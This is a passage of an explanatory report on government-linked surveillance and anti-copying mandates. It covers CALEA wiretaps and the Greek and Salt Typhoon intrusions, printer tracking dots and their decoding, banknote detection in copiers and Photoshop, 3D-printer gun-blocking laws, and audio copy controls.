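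Universities, technology firms and campaign groups sued. In June 2006 the appeals court in Washington upheld the extension by two votes to one, in *American Council on Education v. FCC*. The statute exempts companies only "insofar as" they provide information services, so the majority accepted that a broadband provider could be exempt for its email and covered for the connection that carries it. Judge Edwards, who had struck down the FCC's copy-control mandate for televisions a year earlier, dissented. The majority relied partly on judicial deference to agencies. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024 but did not reopen older decisions based on it.

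### The Vodafone Greece affair

Anyone who takes control of a built-in wiretap function can use it. The best-known case happened in Greece, where CALEA did not apply, but it involved switches of a kind that the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson sold around the world. The computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the case in *The Athens Affair* (2007).

The Ericsson switches in Vodafone's Greek network had software that included interception functions, but Vodafone had not bought the companion system that carriers use to order taps and keep a record of them. In 2004 intruders secretly added their own software to several switches. It used the interception functions directly to send copies of calls to prepaid mobile phones. The intruders targeted about a hundred people, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, several ministers and the mayor of Athens.

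The tapping went on for months before it came to light in early 2005, when Ericsson investigated why some text messages had failed to arrive. Vodafone removed the rogue software within days, which alerted the intruders and made them harder to trace. The Greek government disclosed the tapping in February 2006. No court has established who was responsible.

CALEA's rule that an employee must activate each tap would not have prevented this. The rule restrains the police and the carrier, but an intruder who controls the switch can bypass the employee.

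### Salt Typhoon

In September 2024 the press reported that hackers working for the Chinese government, a group investigators call Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telecommunications companies. The group entered at least eight US companies in a campaign that affected dozens of countries, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the hackers entered nine or more, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and targeted the phones of senior politicians, including Donald Trump.

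In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said jointly that the Salt Typhoon hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025) likewise describes access to wiretap and data requests made under CALEA. News coverage often describes Salt Typhoon as a hack of the wiretap system itself, which goes further than the public evidence.

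The hackers obtained information about surveillance requests, which is serious by itself because China could use a list of targets to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. But none of these accounts describes the hackers switching on their own taps, as the intruders did in Athens, or getting into the networks through the intercept function. The FCC attributes the break-ins to publicly known software flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. A carrier with no wiretap function could have had the same flaws, though it would have had no stored wiretap requests to steal.

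Gallagher also describes a report that CISA commissioned in 2022 and withheld from the public for four years. It warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American networks. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the hacks. He may be right, but Congress might not have acted, and the hackers did not get in through SS7, an old signalling protocol and a prominent weakness in the report. Former officials told Gallagher that the group used SS7 only for some early reconnaissance.

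Hackers also target the systems that police use to manage wiretaps. In February 2026 the FBI noticed unusual activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. The Justice Department later classed the breach as a "major incident", according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The network was unclassified and held the results of pen registers and other legal orders, according to Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026). The intruders exploited the infrastructure of a supplier to a commercial internet provider. The Justice Department did not name a culprit in its notice to Congress. The network was the FBI's own system, separate from the intercept equipment that CALEA requires of carriers.

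### The FCC's 2025 ruling and its reversal

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office, the FCC ruled that CALEA already obliged carriers to secure their networks. It relied on section 105, which requires carriers to ensure that interceptions on their switching premises happen "only" with lawful authority. The FCC reasoned that carriers must therefore prevent all unauthorised interception, including by foreign hackers.

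The ruling took effect at once. In it, the FCC said that carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic precautions such as changing default passwords, requiring a second proof of identity at login and fixing known software flaws. The precautions had to cover the whole company, because a hacker who enters through an office computer can reach even a well-protected switch. The FCC also proposed rules that would have required security plans from a much wider group, including broadcasters and satellite companies.

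Three trade associations asked the agency to reconsider, and EPIC, a privacy group, opposed their request. In November 2025 the agency, with a new majority under Chairman Brendan Carr, voted two to one to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal.

The majority reasoned that the FCC could enforce CALEA only through formal rules, and that the agency had issued this interpretation without asking for public comment. It also reasoned that Section 105 covers interception within a carrier's "switching premises", which does not naturally include the carrier's billing system or office email. Finally, it noted that courts have generally read "interception" to mean capturing communications as they travel, while much of what hackers steal is stored data.

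Carr and his colleagues also thought the ruling was bad policy because it set the same vague standard for every carrier and did not specify which weaknesses to fix first. They preferred voluntary cooperation, under which carriers had agreed to patch equipment faster, tighten access and share more information about threats. Carr said intelligence officials had warned him that regulating then would discourage companies from cooperating.

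Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented. She read section 105 as placing a security duty on carriers and noted that voluntary cooperation had already failed to stop Salt Typhoon. "Handshake agreements without teeth will not stop state-sponsored hackers," she wrote. She had proposed a proper rulemaking, which could have addressed any lack of clarity and public comment, but the majority declined.

The majority seems to have the better reading of the statute, at least on the switching premises. Congress wrote section 105 to control who may turn on a wiretap, and it is hard to read that as a duty to secure every computer in a company. But that argument does not explain why the FCC also dropped the proposed rules, which rested partly on other laws and would have gone through public comment. Carriers' promises since then are not binding, and the public has no standard for judging them.

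In June 2026 the FCC required participants in the national emergency alert systems to use strong passwords, prompt software fixes and firewalls, according to SC Media's *FCC approves new cybersecurity rules for emergency alerts and undersea cables* (2026). Seven months earlier, it had declined to require much the same precautions across telephone networks. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment or connections in the United States. One of their networks appeared on routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used.

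### Why the mandate lasted

CALEA has survived industry lobbying for Congress to change it, two rounds of litigation and the worst telecommunications hack in American history. The explicit statute clearly helped, because when the FCC extended CALEA to broadband, it could point to a clause about services that replace the telephone. The 2025 ruling, which had much less support in the text, lasted ten months.

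It also mattered that CALEA regulates carriers, which buy switches from a few manufacturers, cannot move their networks abroad, and pass the cost to customers who never see the feature. Buyers had to choose Clipper, but telephone customers who disliked CALEA could not buy ordinary service without the wiretap capability.

The effect of the public money is harder to assess. It gave the companies a reason to cooperate and paid for nearly all of the software, yet most wired switches still lacked a working intercept function after the FBI had spent almost all the money it would ever spend. Much of the progress came as carriers replaced old equipment, but the FBI's licences covered the new switches too, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the money from that of the replacements.

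CALEA's most important advantage over Clipper was probably that telephone companies had been carrying out wiretaps for decades, and the law required them to keep doing so with new equipment. The companies argued about cost, deadlines and who would write the standard, which money and extensions could settle, whereas Clipper's opponents objected to the government holding the keys at all.

The law has also lasted because it requires less than the police want. It does not cover encryption that the carrier cannot undo, or many of the services that people now use instead of telephone calls. After Salt Typhoon, CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which police cannot read through a CALEA wiretap.

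## Identification dots in colour printers

A machine identification code is a pattern of tiny dots that identifies the colour printer or copier that made a page. Manufacturers have been adding the dots to colour laser printers since the 1990s, though no known law requires them. The dots came from unpublished agreements between manufacturers and governments, whereas CALEA came with a published statute, a budget and government audits.

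### How a printer marks a page

When a colour laser printer prints in colour, its firmware adds a faint grid of yellow toner dots to the user's document. Each dot is about a tenth of a millimetre wide and about a millimetre from its neighbours, according to Schmeh's *News about the yellow dots on laser printouts*. The pattern appears about 150 times on an A4 sheet, so an investigator can read it from a scrap of paper or a page mostly covered in text.

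Designers chose yellow because most people see it less well than other colours, as the patent *Method and apparatus for detecting photocopier tracking signatures* explains. The dots are nearly invisible on white paper under ordinary light, but they look black under a blue lamp because yellow toner absorbs blue light.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had campaigned against Clipper, broke one of these codes in 2005. Supporters sent in printouts, and the team photographed the dots with a $60 children's microscope. Decoding them took about a week and cost less than $1,000, according to Cheung in *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*.

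EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explains the code used by Xerox's DocuColor series, a grid 15 columns wide and 8 rows high. Below the top row, the rows are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. To read a column, one adds up the values of the rows that contain a dot. Columns 11 to 14 hold the printer's serial number, two digits to a column, and the reader starts from the right. The guide's example is the serial number 00654321, which would look like this:

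| Row | Column 11 | Column 12 | Column 13 | Column 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | | ● | ● | ● |
| 64 | | | ● | |
| 32 | | ● | | |
| 16 | ● | | | |
| 8 | | ● | | |
| 4 | ● | | | |
| 2 | | ● | | |
| 1 | ● | ● | ● | |
| **Value** | 21 | 43 | 65 | 00 |

Column 13, for instance, has dots in the rows worth 64 and 1, which makes 65.

The top row is for detecting errors. The printer adds a dot there whenever a column would otherwise have an even number of dots, so every correct column has an odd number. The value in column 13 is written with two dots, so the printer adds a third at the top. Column 11 already has three, so the printer adds none. Column 1 is used to check the rows in the same way.

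Suppose a speck of toner looks like a dot in column 12, in the row worth 4. The column would then read 47 instead of 43 and contain six dots, and the row would also contain an even number of dots. The false dot is where the faulty column and row cross, so the reader can remove it.

The dots record the date and time of printing. A decoding program, EFF's *docucolor.cgi* (2005), takes the minute from column 2, the hour from column 5, and the day, month and year from columns 6, 7 and 8. For a page printed at 14:30 on 9 March 2005, those columns would read 30, 14, 9, 3 and 5. EFF's team never worked out what column 15 meant.

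### From the dots to the owner

The code contains a serial number but no name, so investigators need the manufacturer to identify the printer's owner. According to van Beusekom, Schreyer and Breuel in *Automatic Counterfeit Protection System Code Classification*, a licensed laboratory extracts the code and sends it to the manufacturer, which looks up the owner in its database.

The database depends on sales records. In a request for US Secret Service records, EFF (2005) said that a distributor usually takes the buyer's details at the time of sale, and that the distributor or manufacturer can later match them to the serial number. Manufacturers also learn where their copiers are from service contracts and registrations. A printer is harder to trace once its first owner has sold it privately. Dutch railway police were using the codes in 2004 to investigate a large operation that forged train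 tickets.

In an office, the serial number may lead only to a machine that fifty people share. But many of these machines keep logs that can connect a print job to a particular computer or user account. Investigators who already have a suspect's printer do not need the manufacturer's help, because they can print a test page and compare the dots.

### Origins and disclosure

By the end of the 1980s, colour copiers had become good enough to worry investigators of forged banknotes. Xerox applied for a US patent on a marking system in October 1993 and received it in 1996, according to *Revealing Traces in printouts and scans* (2022), a study by dys2p, a privacy-minded shop in Leipzig.

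Japanese manufacturers were involved by July 1997, when their trade association, JBMA, drafted *An Action Plan for Providing Decoding Software for Payment*, which the US government later released. The association had itself paid for the decoding software, and it described a stable supply as "a social obligation for all parties involved". It also claimed that the software had proved effective against banknote counterfeiting, but it had an interest in saying so because it was looking for someone else to pay for it.

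The public learned of the dots in the autumn of 2004, when PC World magazine reported first on the Dutch investigation and then on the US government's use of the codes. Lorelei Pagano, a counterfeiting specialist at the Secret Service, told the magazine that the government obtained information from the dots only in the case of "a criminal act". German privacy campaigners gave Canon a mock prize that year for marking copies without telling its customers.

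### Agreement without a known law

In October 2005 EFF announced that it had broken the DocuColor code. The Secret Service had by then admitted that the tracking information was part of a deal with selected manufacturers, according to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*. Xerox had been fairly open about this in Germany. In a product sheet for the DocuColor 5252, it told customers that it had fitted the marking system in line with the "Forderung", or demand, of numerous governments. (EFF's English translation has the milder word "standards".)

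The evidence suggests that printer companies added the dots at a government's request, not because a law required them. Schneier (2014), in *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques*, shared the abstract of a paper by Embar, McHugh and Wesselman, who found no law or regulation that required printer companies to track users this way. They also found none that stopped the companies from ending the practice or letting customers opt out.

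EFF asked ten federal agencies for their records. In December 2008 the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (2008), which prints American banknotes, released papers on its contacts with printer manufacturers and with a group of central banks that works against counterfeiting. Some of the papers EFF obtained suggested that every major manufacturer of colour laser printers had secretly agreed to make its output traceable. In 2015 EFF added a note to its *list printers which do or do not display tracking dots*, saying it still did not know whether this was correct.

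The Secret Service later named companies that had cooperated with it against counterfeiters, including Canon, Brother, HP, Ricoh and Xerox, according to Slashdot's *FOIA Request Shows Which Printer Companies Cooperated With US Government*. This is weaker evidence than the released papers because it comes from a reader's summary on a discussion site, and the companies could have cooperated in ways other than printing dots.

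The best account of what happens when a customer asks about the dots is *Vorsicht* (2019), from ULD, the data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein. ULD needed a new office copier and asked in its tender whether the machine would print identification codes. The dealer did not know. The manufacturer sent a form letter that described its "marking and banknote recognition system" and referred ULD to the central banks' group. ULD bought the machine anyway, examined its colour copies under a pocket microscope and found the dots, which the manual did not mention.

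ULD wrote again to ask about the legal basis, the contents of the code and who could read it. The manufacturer, which dys2p identifies as Canon, cited no law. It pointed to the industry's voluntary commitment and to cooperation with law enforcement that Europol and Interpol had initiated, and said a confidentiality agreement prevented it from explaining more. It would release customer information only to law enforcement agencies investigating crimes. It also denied any responsibility under data protection law, partly because the customer starts each print job.

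The authority concluded that a machine that secretly marks pages, with no way to turn the marking off, does not meet the EU's requirement to build data protection into products. That seems right where the code can be linked to a person, as it often can in an office with print logs. But ULD kept the copier, restricted its functions and advised staff to print in black and white if in doubt. Even as a data protection regulator, it could not get a clear answer or an unmarked machine, so an ordinary buyer has little chance of getting either.

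The text of any agreement remains secret, as do the countries that signed it and anything officials offered or threatened. No outsider has a full list of who can decode the dots. Manufacturers probably needed little persuading, since copiers that could forge money risked prompting legislation, and the dots use almost no toner and do not bother customers, who cannot see them.

### The Dresden study

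For years outsiders could read most of the DocuColor code but none of the others. Then *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher and colleagues, 2018) examined 1,286 prints from 141 printers made by 18 manufacturers. Some of the prints came from a German research centre that had studied the dots earlier.

The researchers, from the Technical University of Dresden, looked for repeating grids of dots and worked out how each grid stored data. They found four encoding systems, one of them previously unknown (Moody, 2018, *Researchers Reveal Details Of Printer Tracking Dots, Develop Free Software To Defeat It*). The grids had 48, 64, 69 or 98 points. The team could extract the manufacturer and serial number from all four, and the date and time from some printers. It also published a free tool to mask the codes, but dys2p found that the tool left the dots on its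 Canon copies unchanged.

Canon's codes are still poorly understood because the Dresden team had too few samples. On dys2p's machine, the pattern has 18 dots in a slanted shape. It doesn't change with the date or the document, so it probably contains a serial number but no time. Schmeh published it as a puzzle for readers of his blog.

TU Dresden's announcement, *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018), describes the dots as present on "almost all color prints" but does not give the share of the 141 printers that had them. In a separate survey, EFF found dots on most of the models it tested. It found none on its 14 Oki models, its four Samsung models or many of Xerox's Phaser printers, but warned that a printer without visible dots might mark pages in some other way.

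In the other survey, dys2p examined 200 documents it had received from companies, associations and public bodies, most of them dated 2020 to 2023. It found a code on 32, but most of the documents were in black and white. Of the 47 it listed as colour, 29 had a code, or about 62 per cent. Some of the rest probably came from inkjet printers, which as far as EFF knows do not print their serial numbers, so the share among colour lasers could be much higher.

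### The Reality Winner case

Many people first heard of the dots in June 2017, when the FBI arrested Reality Winner, an NSA contractor. Winner had sent a classified report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election to The Intercept, a news site, which published a scan of the printout. The scan showed dots from a Xerox DocuColor. Rob Graham, a security researcher, decoded them with EFF's tool and got the date 9 May 2017.

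The FBI's affidavit for the arrest gives a different explanation of how investigators found Winner and does not mention dots. Journalists had shown the government a copy of the report, and officials noticed creases, which suggested that someone had printed it and carried it out of a secure building. An internal audit found that six people had printed the report. Winner was the only one of them whose work computer showed email contact with the news site. According to the affidavit, Winner then admitted to an FBI agent that she had printed the report and sent it by post.

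Commentators often credited the dots anyway. The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018) said the dots had "helped to sink" Winner, and TU Dresden wrote that they had reportedly led to the conviction. The security company Sophos was more careful and called them a possible clue. Graham's date matches the day Winner printed the report, according to the affidavit, so the dots could have confirmed what investigators knew. But the NSA hardly needed them, because its own audit had produced a list of names and the dots identify only a printer and a time.

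### Counterfeiting and other uses

Neither governments nor manufacturers have published how many counterfeiters they have caught using the dots, so it is hard to tell how well the system works. It suits its original purpose, because forging a banknote requires colour printing, which triggers the marking. But a secret code cannot deter people who do not know about it, and those who do can use another kind of printer.

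Most of the known cases involve crimes other than counterfeiting. Schmeh lists four people whom the code presumably helped to convict, none of them a counterfeiter: an arsonist in Berlin, a militant Islamist, a sender of threatening letters and Winner. The Winner case is doubtful for the reasons above. The threatening letters contained internal police information and went to 42 people, and dys2p attributes them to one or more employees of the Berlin police's state security branch. Four cases from one blogger's files cannot show how investigators mostly use the dots, because a routine counterfeiting case would attract less attention.

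Still, nothing stops the dots from being used more widely. Pagano's phrase, "a criminal act", covered far more than forged money. The Recycler's *Digital rights group investigates colour dots on pages* (2015) quotes EFF's warning that no law prevents the Secret Service from tracing other documents. What counts as a crime also varies between countries. EFF says that dissidents and religious minorities rely on anonymity to protect them from repressive governments, and a printer sold in a country with such a government may carry the same code as one sold in Germany.

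Printing in black and white seems to avoid the yellow dots. ULD and dys2p found none on pages their copiers printed that way, although ULD cautioned that a machine might mark such pages in some other way. But three of the 32 marked documents in dys2p's survey looked black and white, perhaps because someone had printed the letterhead in colour beforehand.

EFF stopped updating its list in 2017 and warned that all recent commercial colour laser printers probably print some kind of tracking code, not necessarily in yellow dots. Nobody has published a comparable survey of newer models. Yellow dots are still common enough that Regula, which sells forensic equipment, has added an automatic reader for them to its document-examination software.

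## Banknote detection in copiers, scanners and image editors

Many colour copiers will not copy a banknote, and some image editors will not open a scan of one. Banknote detection stops the machine from making the copy, whereas tracking dots help investigators find a printer after someone has used it for a forgery. A machine can have both features, as the copier that ULD bought did.

Many copiers look for the EURion constellation, a pattern of five small rings on the note. Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro instead used the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS), banknote-detection software that central banks supply to makers of imaging products. Software companies adopted the CDS voluntarily after central banks approached them. The terms on which copier makers adopted ring detection have never become public.

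### The EURion constellation

The rings are usually yellow, green or orange. On euro, dollar and yen notes, one ring sits in the middle with the other four around it. Notes from several other countries, including China and India, have all five rings at the corners of a pentagon. The pattern repeats across the note at different angles. Turning the note doesn't change the distances between the rings, so a copier can check for the same arrangement at any angle. A single set of five is enough to stop some colour copiers.

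Banknotes with the rings began to appear in about 1996, and designers often worked the rings into the artwork. On the Bank of England's £20 note with a portrait of Elgar, the rings were the heads of musical notes. On the US $20 note, they are the zeros in the small yellow "20"s scattered across the background.

Central banks have said almost nothing about the pattern. A patent application from the mid-1990s suggests that Omron, a Japanese electronics company, designed both the rings and the method of detecting them. Markus Kuhn, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, discovered them in early 2002 while experimenting with a Xerox copier that would not reproduce banknotes. He found the pattern on the 10-euro note and named it after the constellation Orion and EUR, the currency code for the euro. The Reserve Bank of India made a rare official mention of it in 2005, using the phrase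 "Omron anti-photocopying feature" in an announcement about a new 50-rupee note.

The rings also work on documents other than money. In December 2025, cheques sent to victims of a data breach at Harvard Pilgrim, an American health insurer, had several sets of them.

### The software in Photoshop

The Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS) came from the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which the central banks of the G10 group of rich countries set up in 2000 to deal with forgery by computer. Digimarc, an American digital watermarking company, wrote the detection code. A digital watermark is a signal hidden in small variations in an image that software can detect but people normally overlook.

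Adobe included the code in Photoshop CS, released in October 2003. The CBCDG asked Adobe not to publicise this, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters*, but the press reported it in January 2004. Anyone who tried to open a picture of a protected note saw an error message with a link to the group's website.

Researchers first assumed that the software was looking for Kuhn's rings. Steven Murdoch (2004), in *Software Detection of Currency*, tested this by generating pieces of banknote images and checking which ones the software identified as currency:

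- One piece of a £10 note contained every known set of rings on the image, but the software did not identify it as currency. The rings were therefore not sufficient.
- The software did identify a very slightly larger piece of the same note, and it still did so after the rings had gone. The rings were therefore not necessary either.
- Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro both blocked a piece of a US $20 note that contained no complete set of rings.
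- An image with exactly the same mix of colours as that $20 piece did not trigger the software, so it could not have been relying on colour alone.

The rings were both necessary and sufficient for detection on the photocopier that researchers had tested earlier. Murdoch concluded that the software used a different system and probably did not rely on the rings.

These experiments ruled out some explanations but could not identify the right one. The programs themselves provided better evidence. Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro gave the same results on borderline images, which suggested that they contained the same code. Murdoch found the letters DMRC, Digimarc's stock symbol, in that code. News reports later confirmed that Digimarc had developed the code for the central banks.

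Murdoch also noticed that the software took a few seconds longer on borderline images than on whole banknotes or ordinary pictures. He suggested that it ran a series of tests, starting with the fastest, and stopped once the combined score was clearly high or low. This was a guess based on how the 2004 versions behaved.

Adobe's spokesman told Route Fifty that many digital colour copiers also used the central banks' technology. A copier may therefore contain both systems, and Murdoch's results do not show that every copier relies on the rings.

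### A voluntary arrangement

The CBCDG provides the software for free. Adobe and Jasc, the publisher of Paint Shop Pro, could not explain to Murdoch's readers how it worked because they had received a finished module without the source code or a description of the algorithm. Both companies said that adding it was optional.

The companies were therefore distributing code they could not inspect. CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the CDS does not track how people use their computers and that independent testing has confirmed this, but does not name the testers. In 2004, a Federal Reserve spokeswoman declined to say how many companies were involved, citing confidentiality agreements.

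Adobe had some bargaining power because it could refuse the module. It rejected earlier versions because they mistook too many ordinary pictures for money. The version it accepted seemed tuned to miss some banknotes rather than block other images, and Murdoch never managed to produce a false alarm. A company legally required to install the module might have had to accept an earlier version.

Some artists and graphic designers complained that the feature would interfere with lawful work, such as advertisements showing money. The software responds to the image and has no information about how the user intends to use it. Adobe answered the publicity by promising to explain the feature on its website and to direct customers to the CBCDG's guide to national laws on reproducing banknotes.

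In 2004 there were also reports that the European Union was drafting a rule to make banknote detection compulsory. It is unclear what became of the draft. The CBCDG still describes adoption by leading manufacturers as voluntary, but adds that a number of countries are considering legislation, import restrictions or a preference in government purchasing for products that detect banknotes. Companies that agreed to the banks' request may have had such measures in mind.

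In 2022 Digimarc and the CBCDG extended their agreement to the end of 2029. The effect on forgery is hard to judge, because the CBCDG reports that counterfeiting remains low but does not estimate how much of that is due to the software. It calls the CDS one layer of protection among several. Murdoch thought a programmer could disable the check in an image editor without much difficulty, so it probably affects mainly casual forgers.

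### Why banknotes are easy to recognise

A currency has only a few current designs, and notes of the same design look nearly identical. A forger cannot change the design much, because shopkeepers have to mistake the copy for a real note.

Central banks both design the notes and commission the detector, so they can add a mark whose only purpose is to make detection easy. Detecting a note is then closer to reading a barcode than to recognising an unfamiliar object. The banks can also replace older notes that lack the mark. The US $100 note gained the rings with its 2009 series, although the $1 note still has none.

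Finally, mistakes do little harm. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to make a perfect colour copy of a banknote, and most owners of a copier or an image editor never discover that the feature exists. Unlike the buyers who rejected Clipper, a customer choosing a photocopier has almost no reason to avoid one that detects money.

### From banknotes to gun parts

Several American states have considered extending the idea to 3D printers, which can make toys, artificial limbs and aircraft parts, but also guns without serial numbers. In ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026), Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, compared the proposed controls to the way commercial printers do not print US currency.

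Police are finding more home-made guns. They reported about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes to the federal government in 2017 and almost 27,500 in 2023, according to Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*. The federal report behind those figures did not specify how many were made with 3D printers.

Three states considered binding laws on the printers themselves in 2026:

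| State | Outcome | When the requirement applies |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Became law on 27 May | One year after the state issues rules, if experts find blocking feasible |
| California | Became law on 26 September | One year after the state issues guidance, if an industry body first publishes a suitable standard |
| Washington | Died on 12 March | Would have applied from 1 July 2027 |

New York's law was part of a budget bill that became Chapter 55 of the year's laws (LegiScan, *NY S09005*, 2026). It bans the sale of any 3D printer without "blocking technology", which must check each design and stop the job if the result would be a gun or an illegal gun part. The definition of a printer in the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) also covers machines that cut material away, such as computer-controlled mills.

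The state has 90 days to convene a group of experts, who then have a year to recommend standards. After that, the state has nine months to write rules, and the ban begins a year later. If every stage takes the full time, selling unequipped printers will become illegal in about mid-2029. But if the experts decide that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state does not have to write rules until they decide that it is.

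A seller in the gun industry could owe $5,000 for each unlawful sale under the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026). Gunsmiths with both state and federal licences can still buy an unequipped printer if the attorney general approves the purchase.

California's bill was stricter at first. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes the June draft, which would have required the state's Department of Justice to write performance standards by September 2028 and banned printers without blocking technology from December 2029. Manufacturers would have had to certify each model, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Disabling the blocking to make guns would have been a crime.

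Legislators removed most of this in August. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), makes the ban depend on ASTM International, a private organisation that writes technical standards. From July 2027 the department must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If a published standard demonstrates that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to issue guidance, and the ban begins a year after that. If no standard exists by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking and the ban may never begin.

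Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, predicts that ASTM will never publish a standard because reliable detection is impossible. Stevenson founded Fabbaloo, a 3D-printing news site that campaigned against the bill. The prediction is more confident than the evidence allows, but the law gives ASTM unusual power. CALEA also relied on an industry standard, which arrived years late, but the police could ask the FCC to write a better one. California has no such alternative if ASTM does nothing.

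Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) suggests that legislators wanted to avoid voting against a gun-control bill and left ASTM to take the blame for ending it. This is speculation, but the change must have made the bill easier to support. The Assembly approved the final version 60 to 18, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026).

California's law does not affect people who keep the printers they already own, but it might affect people who sell them, because the final text omits the June draft's exemption for second-hand machines. The final text also drops an exemption for printers sold only to certain industrial companies, so manufacturers of expensive professional machines now have a reason to take an interest in the standard.

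The most technically demanding bill was Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026), which would have required blocking features that even a user with significant technical skill could not defeat. It never left committee. Legislators instead passed HB 2320, which concerns people's intent to make guns and has little effect on ordinary printing, according to Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*.

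### Recognising a shape

To 3D-print an object, a user starts with a digital model of its shape. A program called a slicer divides the model into layers and converts them into G-code, a list of movements for the printer. EFF's *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026) explains that the printer carries out these movements without any representation of the finished object.

California's June draft described putting the check in either the printer's firmware or the slicer. The firmware would have to reconstruct the shape from the movements in the incoming G-code before comparing it with known gun parts, and EFF argues that printers could do this only by uploading every job to a remote server. If the check were in the slicer, the printer would accept G-code only from approved software, which would sign each job cryptographically, so owners could no longer choose their own slicer.

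Either way, the detector would compare each design with a library of gun parts and reject anything too similar. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, a geometric-search company, told Lieb that the technology was mature and ready for this use, though Physna has an interest in saying so because it sells such technology. All3DP, a 3D-printing publication, says that working gun-detection software for printers does not yet exist, and that it could find no information about one product cited in several bills except a 2024 press release.

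Both positions could be right. Software can probably find close copies of a known file, but deciding whether an unfamiliar shape belongs to a gun is much harder. A harmless pipe can resemble a barrel. Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that an S-shaped wall hanger might resemble the part that converts a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun.

Even a small error rate would matter, because people use 3D printers to make many different things. An industry association estimates that there are more than three million 3D printers worldwide. If each ran one job a day, and detectors wrongly blocked one lawful job in a thousand, they would stop about 3,000 lawful prints every day. Making the detectors less sensitive would reduce that number but let more gun parts through.

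Supporters can reply that a detector does not need to catch everything. California's June draft called for a high degree of accuracy but expressly ruled out requiring perfect detection. At a minimum, a detector had to be able to catch files that people commonly share online, including modified versions. Bragg has described young people learning to print guns from videos, and a simple filter might stop some of them. Some parts also have to fit a factory-made gun, which limits how much their shape can vary.

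But such a filter would do less than the public comparison with banknotes implies. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that criminals would change their designs or print elsewhere. He said of the New York and California legislation that "it's not going to work" and called it mostly a political statement, but his association supports it. *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* adds that people who commit gun violence nearly always use commercial firearms, so even a perfect filter would address only a small part of the problem.

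The comparison fails mainly because nobody controls the design of home-made guns as central banks control the design of money. Fabbaloo (2011) made this point fifteen years before the state laws, noting that there are few things people must not print on paper, while objects are "infinite in their variety". A central bank knows what a new note will look like before anyone can copy it, and can add a mark for copiers to detect. New York has authorised a library of gun designs that will include scans of weapons the police have seized, so some designs will enter it only after someone has made the gun. Software for recognising forbidden AI workloads would face a similar problem, because people can rewrite those workloads.

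Schneier's *3D Printer Surveillance* compares the New York proposal to digital rights management, the copy locks on films and music, because both try to stop general-purpose computers from doing specific things. Film studios, like central banks, can at least mark their own products. In the early 2000s, the studios asked the US government to require every digital television receiver to obey such a mark.

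## The broadcast flag and copy controls in consumer electronics

The studios wanted digital television signals to carry a broadcast flag, a marker that would make receivers restrict redistribution of the programme. The FCC mandated it in 2003, but a federal court struck the rule down in May 2005, eight weeks before manufacturers had to comply. Congress had already passed two narrower copy-control laws, which took effect, and had let a much broader bill lapse.

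### Two laws that took effect

Analogue tape loses quality with every copy, which limited the harm home taping could do to record sales. Digital audio tape, which went on sale in Japan in 1987, could be copied without that loss. Record companies threatened to sue anyone who sold the recorders in the United States, and songwriters and music publishers sued Sony in 1990. The music and electronics industries eventually settled, and Congress enacted their agreement as the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992.

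The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 requires consumer digital audio recorders to contain the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. When a recorder copies a compact disc through a digital cable, it reads two markers sent with the sound. One indicates whether the recording is under copyright, and the other whether it is an original. The recorder makes the copy but marks it as a copy, and a second recorder that detects this mark will not record. An owner can therefore make a hundred tapes from one disc but cannot make digital copies of the tapes.

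Manufacturers also had to pay the music industry a royalty of 2 per cent on recorders and 3 per cent on blank media. In return, the Act barred copyright suits against consumers for noncommercial recording.

The Act covers only devices whose recording function exists mainly to copy music, so it leaves out computers. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California held that it also left out the Rio, an early portable MP3 player that loaded songs from a computer's hard disk. By then people were copying music on computers, which the Act did not require to obey the markers. The Act is still in force but now has little effect, mainly because it leaves out computers, though that exemption probably made it easier to pass.

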